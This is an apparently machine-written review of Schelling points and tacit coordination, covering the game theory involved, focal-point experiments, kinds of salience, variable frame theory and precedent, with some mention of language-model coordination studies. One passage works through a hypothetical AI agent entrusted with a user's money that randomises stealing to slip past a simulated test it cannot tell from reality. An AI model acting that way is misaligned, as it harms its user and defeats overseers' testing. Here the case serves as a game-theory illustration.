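# Schelling points and coordination between agents that reason alike without communicating

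## The games and the terms

In tacit coordination, agents must choose without communicating, and they do well only if their choices fit together. In a standard example, two people in separate rooms each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if they name the same one. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, count 10,000 possible pairs of answers, of which 100 win, so two people who pick at random succeed once in a hundred tries on average. People usually do much better because a few numbers stand out, as the economist Thomas Schelling reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An option that people converge on because each expects the other to see that it stands out is called a focal point or Schelling point. Agents who reason in the same way may have another route to success, because they can expect to reach the same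 answer.

Standard game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, recommends no number at all. Seeing why takes some vocabulary.

### Strategies and equilibria

A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff measures how much the player values that outcome, for whatever reason. A strategy is a plan for what to do at every point where the player might have to act. In the games below, each player acts once without knowing what the other does, so a strategy is just a choice of one option. Such moves count as simultaneous even if they happen at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that fix their marketing plans months apart, neither knowing what the other has fixed.

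A player's best response is the strategy that pays her most, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes it as a complete prediction of the players' behaviour that everyone could believe and still have reason to fulfil. If Ann and Bob both name 37, either would lose the prize by switching to another number alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same is true of all 100 possible matches, and they all pay the same. The equilibrium concept rules out mismatches but doesn't determine which match the players will choose.

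A pure strategy picks one option for certain, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each option. Theorists disagree about whether the player really randomises or the probabilities only express the other player's uncertainty. On either reading, the only answer to the number game that standard theory can single out is to mix evenly over all the numbers, which does poorly. Game theorists normally assume that the names of the options make no difference to a rational player, and *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strategy which ignores names must give all *n* options the same probability. That strategy matches with probability 1/*n* whatever the other player does. No strategy can guarantee more, because every answer has a 1/*n* chance of matching a partner who picks evenly. With 100 numbers, that is a 1 in 100 chance, the same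 as guessing blindly. To do better, the players have to use the labels, such as the fact that one option is "1" and another is "37".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge from common knowledge. If every student in a class happens to know that the teacher will be late, the fact is mutual knowledge, though each may think she is the only one who knows. If someone announces it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which makes it common knowledge. Common knowledge that both players will say 37 would settle the number game, but it is hard to see how they could get it by thinking harder about each other. Bob has reason to say 37 only if he expects Ann to say it, she has reason to say it only if she expects him to, and each expectation depends on a further one.

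Common knowledge that both players are rational does not stop this regress. Ann may say 50 because she is sure Bob will, while Bob says 1 because he is sure Ann will. They lose, though each chose the best response to their own belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) states that common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for players to reach a Nash equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality does rule out choices that fail a test of dominance. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a player a better result whatever the other player does. A rational player avoids dominated strategies, expects a rational opponent to avoid them too, and can eliminate them in turn. This eliminates nothing in the number game, because every number is the best reply to itself.

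### Four games

Four small games cover the cases that matter. In each table, Ann chooses the row and Bob chooses the column, and each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

The number game is a large version of the matching game, which many textbooks call a pure coordination game. The players earn something only if they choose the same option, and they earn the same amount whichever option that is.

| Matching game | Bob: A | Bob: B |
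|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

With *n* options there are *n* pure equilibria, and the players are equally happy with any of them. They only need to choose the same one, but the payoffs don't indicate which.

In the divergence game the players earn something only if they choose different options.

| Divergence game | Bob: A | Bob: B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
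| Ann: B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A dropped telephone call is a familiar case. If both people ring back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. Ballestero and colleagues give an example from hiring, in which two firms screen the same applicants and each firm's software can use either CVs or reference letters. When the two programs use different documents, 73 per cent of the workers each firm hires are highly productive. When both use the same documents, they make the same mistakes and the share falls to 69 per cent.

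When there are two options, matching and diverging differ only in their labels, because swapping the names of Bob's options turns one table into the other. The labels matter because both players see the same names and both know it. Shared names help players who want to match but hinder those who want to differ, because any reason Ann finds for taking A is just as good a reason for Bob. Players who want to differ need to break the symmetry between them, either with a role (the person who made the call rings back) or with chance. Chance works well when there are many options. If two people must name different numbers from 1 to 100, 9,900 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, so they succeed 99% of the time if each picks uniformly at random, compared with half the time when there are two options.

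Hi-Lo is a matching game in which one match is better than the other for both players.

| Hi-Lo | Bob: High | Bob: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to Gold and Colman's *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018), Schelling introduced the Hi-Lo game and the economist Michael Bacharach named it. Any positive payoffs will do, so long as matching on High gives more than matching on Low and a mismatch gives nothing. Both matches are equilibria and neither option dominates the other, even though High looks like the obvious choice, because the best response to a partner who chooses Low is Low. Suppose matching on High gives each player 2 and matching on Low gives each 1. If Ann thinks Bob will choose High with probability *p*, she expects 2*p* from High and 1 − *p* from Low, so High is better only if *p*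 is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 she is indifferent, so there is a further equilibrium in which both players choose High with probability 1/3. Each then gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 they would get by always matching on Low.

The players need to reach the better equilibrium, but standard theory does not imply that they will. Making them less selfish would not change this. Gold and Colman consider players who each weigh the other's payoff alongside their own, in any proportion, and the payoff table stays the same because the two payoffs in every cell are equal.

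In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium. In the usual story, the police hold two suspects separately and offer each leniency for informing on the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and informing counts as defecting.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bob: Cooperate | Bob: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann: Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating for both players, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each of them 1, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. The order of the four payoffs defines the game. Gold and Colman also require that two cooperators earn more between them (here 4) than a defector and a cooperator do (here 3).

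The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same outcomes on the diagonal as Hi-Lo, 2 each or 1 each, but it differs in whether players who could talk would have reason to keep an agreement. In Hi-Lo they would agree on High, and each would then have reason to play it. The same is true of an agreement to match on A, or of one that sends Ann to A and Bob to B in the divergence game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the more firmly Ann trusts Bob to keep an agreement to cooperate, the surer she can be of getting 3 by breaking it. The outcome the players need to reach is not an equilibrium. The dominance argument assumes, as the encyclopedia's entry on epistemic foundations makes explicit, that each player takes the other's choice to be independent of her own. Few people would question this assumption when the players are strangers, but it becomes contentious when Bob is a copy of Ann.

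### Standing out and reasoning alike

These games raise two separate questions. One is what makes an option stand out to both players, so that each can expect the other to choose it. The other is what follows if both players reason alike.

Salience and likeness between players can each occur without the other. Two people who think differently will both notice the one red tile among nine white ones. Two copies of a computer program may both name 61 because of a quirk in the code, although 61 stands out to nobody. Salience matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players can see which outcome they would like to share. If anything about the players makes a difference there, it is their likeness. Ann's likeness to Bob helps her predict his choice, which nobody disputes. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that it is controversial whether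 she should also treat her own choice as evidence of what he will do.

"Alike" can also mean several things. Ballestero and colleagues treat a player as a procedure that takes an input, such as the instructions and whatever else the player knows, and outputs a probability for each option. Two players may then share the input, the procedure, or both.

Agents share information when they know the same facts about the game and about each other, though they may draw different conclusions. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) describes an experiment in which a change in information alone changed the right choice. Pairs of language models had to converge on a word, and each model had a persona with a profession. In one condition, both models were told the other's persona. In another, only the first model was told the second's. The first model then had to choose the word that fitted its partner's profession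 rather than its own, since its partner had no way of knowing the first model's profession. The second model had to infer this and choose the word that fitted its own profession.

Agents that reason alike would draw the same conclusions from the same information, but they often have different information. Two graduates of the same military academy may read maps the same way and still fail to meet because their maps differ. Agents can also be alike to different degrees. Kundu and colleagues observe that AI agents may have a common design, run on the same language model, or merely behave alike because their models learned from overlapping data.

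Exact copies run the same procedure on the same information. No two people meet this standard, not even identical twins. Kundu and colleagues say that agents built on language models would need the same underlying model, the same quantization (the rounding of the model's internal numbers to save memory), the same surrounding software and the same prompt. They consider this rare in practice. Exact copies always share a strategy, but they are certain to make the same choice only if the strategy is pure, meaning that it involves no chance, or if their random draws are linked. If the strategy picks A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, two copies drawing independently will match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46 per cent of the time.

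Players who must share a strategy can end up with a lower payoff, as an example in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) shows. An AI agent looks after a user's money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3, but the user first runs the agent once in a simulation that it cannot distinguish from reality, and if it steals there it gets nothing. If the agent steals with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)(1 + 2*p*), which peaks at 9/8 when *p* = 1/4. Two distinct players with the same goal could do better if one always invested and the other always stole. Half the time the investor would be in the simulation and the other player would get 3, so the pair would average 3/2. Two copies of one agent cannot split the roles like this, because neither can know which role to take.

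## Focal points and the evidence that people find them

### Schelling's questions

People are never exact copies of one another, so research on how they coordinate has mostly dealt with options that stand out. *The Strategy of Conflict* introduces the subject in its third chapter with a man who loses his wife in a department store, when the couple have not agreed where to meet if this happens. He can't just predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts that he will go. According to Schelling, they need a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure that it is obvious to both. Such a place is a focal point. It need not be convenient or sensible, since "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". According to Myerson, anything in people's shared culture, history or surroundings that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them all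 to expect it, and each then does best by playing their part in it.

Schelling tried a series of puzzles on a sample he called unscientific. In each puzzle, people won only if their answers matched those of a partner or of the whole group.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555 | 37 of 41 chose 7, 100 or 13, with 7 slightly ahead of 100 |
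| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left, and all but 3 of the rest chose a square on the same diagonal |
| Choose a place to meet in New York City | More than half chose Grand Central Station |
| Choose a time for that meeting | Nearly everyone chose noon |
| Write a positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money, which you receive if all name the same | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
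| Divide $100 into piles A and B exactly as your partner does | 36 of 41 split it evenly |

If the 41 people had ticked squares at random, only two or three would have ticked the top left one. Schelling also asked people to imagine that they and a partner had parachuted into unknown country, with identical maps and no way to contact each other. Seven out of eight chose the bridge as their meeting place.

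He changed the map and found that an option should be unique as well as prominent. Most people went to the house if the map had one house and many crossroads, but to the crossroads if it had one crossroads and many houses. On a map with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Even if houses are more noticeable than crossroads, two people who both head for a house have only a one in three chance of meeting when there are three equally prominent houses.

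Schelling also tried to construct a case with no focal point. He told people the result of a first ballot and rewarded them for voting with the majority on the second. When the candidate Robinson led Jones by a single vote, 20 of 22 people voted for Robinson. He then had the two tie, expecting the votes to scatter, but 16 of 18 people chose Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier in the list.

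Larger groups do not always converge so well. *Coordination*, a set of lecture slides (Wang, 2024), describes a contest that GAMES magazine ran in 1989. Readers chose one of nine celebrities as President, and the prize went to someone who had picked the most popular name. The television star Bill Cosby got 1,489 votes and the businessman Lee Iacocca, whom people had mentioned as a real candidate, got 1,155. Readers had no way to agree on whether to choose by fame, which favored Cosby, or by politics, which favored Iacocca.

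### Imagination, culture and labels

Schelling thought that finding a focal point may take imagination more than logic, and he compared the task to puns and anagrams rather than chess. The number question takes both. People who are just asked to pick a number tend to give answers like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1, which are too varied for a player to identify a favourite. But a player who asks which positive number is unique can use logic to reach 1, because it is the smallest. Thinking to ask about uniqueness takes imagination, since nothing in the payoffs suggests the question.

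The clues also depend on who the players are and what they know about each other. Schelling wrote that people lost on a circular plain might all head for its centre, but that only someone versed in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. The answer "Grand Central" came from a sample in New Haven, Connecticut. In a 2005 interview with *Region Focus*, the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling recalled that many respondents were students at Yale, where he was then teaching. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) notes that New Yorkers who never take a train from that station might answer differently.

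Schelling gave the interviewer another example from his travels across the United States with two companions. All three thought of a city's main post office as the place to meet, because each had given his mother a list of cities where he would look for mail before leaving home, and the letters would arrive at the main post office. A stranger with the same map would not have had that reason to go there.

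Schelling rejected the usual assumption that labels make no difference to a rational player. He held that labels do affect people's choices and that they should, because players who use them win more often. A normative theory, which recommends choices, must do at least as well as people do without it. Players who ignore labels can only guess at random. But when Schelling's sample could write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1, so about 16 in 100 pairs would have matched on that answer alone.

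He made the same point with a pack of cards. One player chooses a card and the other tries to guess it. If the first player wants the guess to fail, she should choose at random, which limits her opponent to a 1 in 52 chance however clever he is. That limit hurts them both if she wants him to succeed, so each has to find a card that the other will think of too.

This is a good argument against telling players to ignore labels, but it doesn't tell them which label to use. Schelling doubted that any theory could do so without evidence. Wang quotes his comparison to a joke, which nobody can prove funny by formal deduction. Even drawing up a payoff table changes the problem, because it puts the options in order, with a first, a middle and a last. Schelling observed that a table with infinitely many rows and columns is formally the same game as "write a positive number", but fewer people pick the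 table's equivalents of 3, 7 and 13.

### Three kinds of salience

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) turned Schelling's puzzles into a controlled experiment. It distinguished three ways labels can lead people to the same answer, and *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) sets out the 1994 paper's definitions.

An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to mind when she has no reason to prefer one option to another. Someone who has to name a flower may say "rose" just because she thought of a rose. Mehta and colleagues expected primary salience alone to produce some matching answers, because people with similar experiences tend to think of similar things.

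An option has secondary salience if a player chooses it because she expects it to have primary salience for others. She may think of a tulip first but answer "rose" because she believes most people think of roses first. Her success depends on how well she judges other people's first thoughts.

Schelling salience comes from a rule for choosing that would tend to produce a match if both players followed it. "Choose the smallest" is such a rule for positive numbers. It leads to 1 even if everyone knows that 1 is nobody's first thought. Abitbol notes that secondary and Schelling salience can overlap, because "choose whatever comes to most people's minds" is also a rule that both players could follow.

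### Picking and matching

Mehta and colleagues randomly divided 178 university students into two groups and asked both groups the same 20 questions. The 88 students in one group could give any answer they liked, while the 90 in the other earned money if their answer matched a partner's.

To compare the groups, the researchers needed a measure of agreement that takes account of every answer and not just the most popular one. They used the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. Suppose that *N* people answer a question and that *m*ᵢ of them give answer *i*. There are *N*(*N* − 1) ways to draw one person and then another, and *m*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − 1) of these give two people who both chose *i*. Adding up over all the answers gives

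*C* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

If ten people name a flower and six say rose, three say tulip and one says daisy, then 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of the 10 × 9 = 90 possible draws match, so the index is 36/90 = 0.40. Two copies drawing independently in the same proportions would match 46 per cent of the time. The index is slightly lower because it excludes pairs of a person with herself, and the difference shrinks as the group grows.

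Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails give an index of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for people choosing at random. The 24 people who ticked the top left square give at least 0.34, compared with 1 in 16 for random ticks. But the 12 out of 41 who named $1,000,000 add only 0.08 to the index, so most pairs can fail to match even when one answer is by far the most popular.

Wang lists the most common answers to seven of the questions in the 1994 experiment.

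| Question | Most common answer when picking | Most common answer when matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Him (53%) | Him (84%) |
| Flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
| Year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| Colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| Boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
| Date | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) |
| Number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |

On a coin toss, 87 per cent of the people trying to match ("matchers") said heads, much as in Schelling's sample. The year question produced one of the largest differences between pickers and matchers. Many pickers gave the year of their own birth, according to the American Economic Association, while most matchers gave the current year, 1990. Even where both groups had the same favourite, matchers were much more likely to agree. The chance that two random people would both say "rose" was about 12 per cent for pickers and 44 per cent for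 matchers.

Agreement among the pickers shows only that they were alike. If many people think of roses, two of them will often give the same answer without considering each other. The matchers were about as alike as the pickers, because people were assigned to the groups at random, so likeness can't explain why the matchers agreed more. They had a reason to care what someone else would say, and they changed their answers accordingly. This is strategic thinking, though it may be shallow. A student who says 1990 may have thought "most people will say this year" and stopped there.

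In 2025, Ballestero and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Americans in which pickers could also win a bonus, for giving valid answers. The index, which they call the agreement rate, still rose from 14 per cent among pickers to 31 per cent among matchers. This suggests that matchers don't agree more simply because the prospect of money makes them concentrate.

The experiment is less informative about which kind of salience the matchers used. Choosing 1 looks like Schelling salience, since 1 was only the fourth most common answer among pickers. But Pérez-Zapata and Apperly, in *Mindshaping, Coordination, and Intuitive Alignment*, count a new favourite among matchers on only 4 of the 20 questions. On the other 16, secondary salience would also predict the matchers' most common answer. Even a new favourite is not conclusive. Pickers most often said blue and matchers most often said red,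 but the matchers may have followed some rule or may have guessed wrongly what pickers would say. Bardsley and colleagues later tried to separate these explanations by also asking people to guess what a partner would pick.

### When backgrounds differ

All three kinds of salience depend on what the players share. People with different upbringings may have different first thoughts, misjudge each other's first thoughts, or see different rules as natural. University students at one place and time are a favourable case because they have much in common. In *Three International Studies on Pure Coordination Games*, Perez-Zapata, Isoni and colleagues compared British participants with a mixed group from 29 countries. The figures below are for the 27 British participants and 32 members of the mixed group who were trying to match others in their own group. Each figure is the coordination index, the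 chance that two members of the group agreed.

| Name a ... | British group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| sport | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| currency | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| piece of art | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| city | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| recognisable chocolate brand | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| typical dish | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| male singer | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The mixed group did about as well as the British on currencies and art, where people around the world know the same leading examples. It did far worse on cities, chocolate and food, where the obvious answer varies from country to country. But the British participants almost never agreed on a male singer, and the mixed group did better on that question. The samples were small, so the differences on single questions are only rough estimates.

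People within one country can also have different focal points. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly report that even five-year-olds matched one another more often than chance on three of four tasks, but children's answers often differed from adults'. Asked which of four things they would find in a garden, 46 per cent of adults chose a tree and 38 per cent a fence. Among six- and seven-year-olds, 40 per cent chose a bird, 33 per cent a tree and 3 per cent a fence. On those proportions, two adults would match about 36 per cent of the time, but an adult and a child of that age would match about 18 per cent of the time.

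Players who know that their backgrounds differ can adjust. In another of the studies that Pérez-Zapata and Apperly describe, 94 per cent of Chileans named Santiago when they had to name the same city as another Chilean. South Africans matching each other mostly split between Cape Town, with 42 per cent, and Johannesburg, with 37 per cent. A Chilean and a South African who gave these answers would not have matched. But when their partner might come from anywhere in the world, 52 per cent of the Chileans and 64 per cent of the South Africans said New York, so a pair from the two countries would match on that answer about a third of the time. Nobody in either group had named New York when matching a compatriot. New answers like this appeared on 14 of the 15 questions when the partner could be from anywhere, which is much stronger evidence of strategic thought than the 4 in 20 of the 1994 experiment.

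Two people who know each other's nationality can still fail to coordinate if each tries to suit the other, with a Briton naming a South African city and a South African naming a British one. *Three International Studies on Pure Coordination Games* reports a test of this with 100 people from each country. The South Africans' answers for British partners matched what the British had said to each other 22 per cent of the time. The British answers for South African partners matched what the South Africans had said to each other only 7 per cent of the time, so the two groups did not simply swap answers.

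Pérez-Zapata and Apperly take findings like these to show that calling an answer salient doesn't fully explain how people coordinate, because one still has to explain why the same answer is salient to both players. They suggest that people's intuitions become aligned through earlier successful dealings with one another. The comparisons between countries and age groups fit that explanation but don't test it directly, because people from different countries or generations differ in many ways besides whom they have dealt with.

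## How shared descriptions single out one option

Focal points are often unique in some way, like the only house on a map or the smallest positive integer. Uniqueness helps only if both players describe the options in the same few ways and those descriptions make only one option unique, because every option is unique under some description. For example, 37 is the only number that is the twelfth prime, and a player could also find a property that belongs only to 38, or only to 39. A player who considered every possible description would find a reason to choose every number.

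Several theorists have therefore modelled players as choosing among descriptions rather than the options themselves. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* illustrates this with an example of Bacharach's. Two players see identical pictures of nine triangles and a circle, and they win if they mark the same shape. If the triangles all look alike to them, neither player has a description that fits just one triangle, so neither can choose a particular triangle to mark. Each can mark any shape at random, mark one of the triangles at random, or mark the circle. If both adopt the same plan, they match with probability 1/10, 1/9 or 1 respectively. The players now have three plans with unequal chances of success instead of ten equally good matches. This makes the game a form of Hi-Lo, in which one match is the obvious choice even if standard theory doesn't single it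 out.

### Gauthier's two trains

The philosopher David Gauthier seems to have been the first to link the two games, in his 1975 paper "Coordination". In his example, set in 1910, a woman is travelling from Leicester to London, where a friend has agreed to meet her train. When it is too late to get in touch, both realise that two trains arrive at the same time, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither minds which station they meet at. The Midland runs more trains and carries more passengers, so St Pancras stands out.

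Schelling would have let the two friends use that fact directly. Gauthier held that rational players can't, because the fact doesn't change their payoffs. But he thought they could change how they see their options. Each can see the choice as one between seeking the salient station and ignoring salience, which means choosing a station at random. If meeting is worth 5 to each of them, the expected payoffs are as follows.

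| Two trains, redescribed | Friend: seek salience | Friend: ignore salience |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller: seek salience | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Traveller: ignore salience | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Gauthier added a Principle of Coordination, under which players should do their parts in an equilibrium that is at least as good for every player as each of the others, and better for someone. Here that means going to St Pancras. The players hardly need the principle in this table, since seeking salience is never worse than ignoring it and is better if the other person might seek it too.

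In *Focal Points*, Janssen (1998) endorses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's objection that anyone who can think of seeking the salient station can also think of seeking the other one. Once the table includes that third option, two players who both seek the non-salient station meet at Marylebone and get 5 each, so there are again two best equilibria. This difficulty arises whenever there are just two options, because if one stands out, the other is the only one that doesn't.

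Sugden instead objects that Gauthier's players must already agree on which feature is salient before they can decide to seek it. They choose St Pancras, as Schelling's players do, but after more reasoning, and Gauthier still does not explain how they recognise the same feature.

### Variable frame theory

Bacharach's variable frame theory, introduced in 1993, starts with ordinary attributes, such as colour and shape, and derives from them which option players should choose. It does not include "the salient one" among the descriptions. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) reviews how the theory works.

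A player's frame is the set of descriptions under which she sees the options, and it depends on which attributes she has in mind when choosing. She doesn't choose her frame. She may be able to tell two shapes apart and still not think about shape. An attribute's availability is the probability that it comes to a player's mind.

A player's options depend on her frame, the attributes she uses to describe the objects. Each attribute sorts the objects into groups, and each group gives her one option. If a group contains a single object, she can choose it. If it contains several, she can only pick one at random, because her frame doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the objects are a red cube, a red ball, a blue ball and a yellow ball. A player who thinks only about shape can choose the cube or pick a ball at random, but she can't choose the yellow ball specifically. She can also disregard shape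 and pick any of the four objects at random.

Her frame also limits what she can believe about her partner. She can wonder whether he has thought about shape only if she has thought about it herself, so she considers only partners who notice the same attributes as she does or fewer.

A complete plan gives an option for every frame a player might have. Two plans form an equilibrium if, whatever frame a player has, her plan gives the best response to what she believes about her partner. There are usually several equilibria, and Bacharach used two principles to choose among them. Payoff dominance rules out an equilibrium if another is better for the players. If the same frame sorts objects into groups of equal size, symmetry disqualification rules out an equilibrium that relies on one of those groups rather than another.

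The second principle addresses the problem that everything is unique under some description. For example, five wine bottles might all differ in colour, while one has the slender shape of a hock bottle and the other four have the shape of a claret bottle. Colour gives the players no reason to favour any bottle, because every bottle is unique in colour. Players who think about shape should choose the hock bottle, since it is the only one of its shape.

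### Ten blocks

In a version of an example that Janssen takes from Bacharach, two players each choose one of ten blocks, and they win if they choose the same one. Two blocks are red and eight are blue. One of the blue blocks has a wavy grain, and the other nine blocks have a straight grain. Both players notice the colours, but each notices the grain only with probability *v*, independently of the other.

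A player who hasn't noticed the grain picks a red block, because that gives her the best chance of matching her partner. If both pick at random from all ten blocks, they match with probability 1/10. The probability is 1/8 if both pick at random from the blue blocks, and 1/2 if both pick at random from the red ones.

A player who has noticed the grain can also choose the wavy block. If all players who notice the grain do this, she matches whenever her partner has noticed it too, which happens with probability *v*. A partner who hasn't noticed it will pick a red block, so they won't match. If the players who notice the grain pick a red block instead, everyone does, and she matches half the time. Choosing the wavy block is therefore the better plan for them only if *v* is above 1/2.

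More generally, players who pick at random from a group of *m* objects match with probability *v*/*m*, where *v* is now the probability that the partner has that group in mind. The chance of matching is therefore higher for small groups and for groups that people are likely to notice. If two blocks had a wavy grain, players who noticed it and picked between those blocks would match with probability *v*/2, which can't exceed the 1/2 they would get from the red blocks.

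The best choice for noticers may not be the best for players on average. Suppose *v* is 0.6 and noticers choose the wavy block. They match 60 per cent of the time. Players who miss the grain match only if their partner also misses it and picks the same red block, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The success rate over all pairs is 0.6² + 0.4²/2, or 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if everyone had picked a red block. Pairs as a whole do better with noticers choosing the wavy block only when *v* is above 2/3.

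### Different labels and equal treatment

Bacharach's players may notice different attributes, but those who notice the same attribute describe it alike. Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, allows labels to differ between players. He distinguishes the game from each player's private description of it, in which a random procedure has attached labels to the strategies. Each player adopts a rule that picks one label from every description she might have, and Sugden applies a criterion of collective rationality to the choice of rules.

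According to Janssen, whether this criterion ensures a match depends on how closely the two players' labels are correlated. For example, if two players choosing between two identical discs on a table always sit side by side, "take the left one" always works. If each player sits at random on one side of the table or the other, any rule about left and right works only half the time.

Janssen's 1995 theory is closer to Bacharach's. It relies on the principle of insufficient reason, under which a player with no reason to distinguish two objects must give them the same probability. This is why a player in the block example can't settle on one particular red block. Janssen allowed for any number of attributes and proved that, apart from special cases such as exact ties, players who reason this way do better than players who ignore the labels and choose at random.

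Ties between equally good options show how much a coordination principle can assume. Suppose everyone notices that one bottle in a row has an unusual shape and another has a gold cap. The players would be certain to match if they all chose the first, or if they all chose the second. Janssen criticises Bacharach's version of the principle for assuming that players will reach one of several equally good equilibria, since players who decide separately have no way to settle on the same one. His own version applies only when there is a single best equilibrium, so it does not select either bottle.

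In *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) extend this approach to a broad class of games. They represent a frame by the symmetries it leaves in the game. A focal point must respect those symmetries, and the players select it by a "meta-norm" that isn't specific to the game. On this account, players need to share both a way of seeing the options and a general norm for choosing among them.

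### What experiments say about frames

To test variable frame theory, researchers have to measure availability separately from people's choices, because otherwise the theory could fit almost any result. If people chose the wavy block, a theorist could say that *v* must have been above 1/2, and if they chose red blocks, the theorist could say that it must have been below 1/2.

Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) ran such a test in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*. According to Janssen, they estimated availability from earlier experiments with the same people and from the participants' written accounts of their reasoning. The results confirmed most of the theory's claims about matching games, including that people weighed how small a group was against how likely their partner was to have it in mind. This is better evidence than a preference for odd objects would be, because someone who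 simply chose the rarest object would choose the wavy block even if few people noticed the grain. But the experiment tested the theory and the estimates of availability together, so errors in the estimates could have made the theory look more or less accurate than it is.

Bacharach and Stahl called the evidence for the theory's assumptions about rationality "mixed", and they showed that players can coordinate under much weaker ones. They combined frames with level-k reasoning, in which level-0 players choose without strategy and higher levels respond to the levels below. Suppose the options are one hock bottle and four claret bottles. A level-0 player who notices their shapes is equally likely to pick either shape, so she takes the hock bottle half the time and each claret bottle one time in eight. A level-1 player who expects this will choose the hock bottle every time. Neither player needs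 payoff dominance or symmetry disqualification. Bacharach and Stahl concluded that frames explain more of people's success than the assumptions about rationality do.

A later experiment also casts doubt on Bacharach's assumption that everyone who notices an attribute has the same, correct idea of how likely others are to notice it. In *The Doors of Perception*, Charness and Sontuoso (2023) had 108 people play ten matching games without feedback. In each game, two partners saw the same three coloured shapes. Before choosing, half of the participants estimated how likely others were to notice the colours, the shapes and the order of the objects. They knew that their partners would not have to make these estimates.

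The estimates varied widely. When the researchers averaged each person's estimates over the ten games, only about 30 per cent of people were at least 95 per cent sure that others would notice the colours. The figure was similar for shapes and less than 15 per cent for order. People tended to choose the object that was the odd one out in the attribute they thought their partner was most likely to notice. The results support Bacharach's account of how people use a frame, but not his assumption that they agree about other people's frames.

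The questions also made coordination worse. They led some people to think about attributes they would otherwise have ignored, especially the order of the objects, while their partners had received no such prompt. In the block example, if nobody notices the grain, everyone picks a red block and half of all pairs match. Someone who notices the grain and overestimates how many others do will choose the wavy block and fail to match a partner who is looking only at colours.

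### Precedent

People who have faced a problem before can often do what worked last time. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that precedent is a form of salience, because an equilibrium can stand out as the one people reached before. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* discusses Lewis's example of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. By convention the original caller rang back, and everyone expected this because callers had done so before.

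Rationality alone doesn't give players a reason to follow precedent. Janssen points out that if players know only that they are all rational, any equilibrium is as good a prediction as the one they reached last time. Two people who met at St Pancras yesterday could meet today by both going back there or by both switching to Marylebone. A third station would break this tie, because "switch" could then mean either of two places, while "go back" would still mean only St Pancras.

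No two situations are exactly alike, so people who follow precedent have to decide which past cases resemble the present one, and in what respect. Lewis wrote that "there are always innumerable alternative analogies". The problem of unique descriptions therefore applies to patterns as well as objects. Every past call in Oberlin fits the rule "the caller rings back", but also the rule "the caller rings back until today and waits from tomorrow". Sugden compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word for anything that is either examined by now and found green or examined later and found blue. Both descriptions fit the evidence equally well, yet nobody expects the next emerald to be blue.

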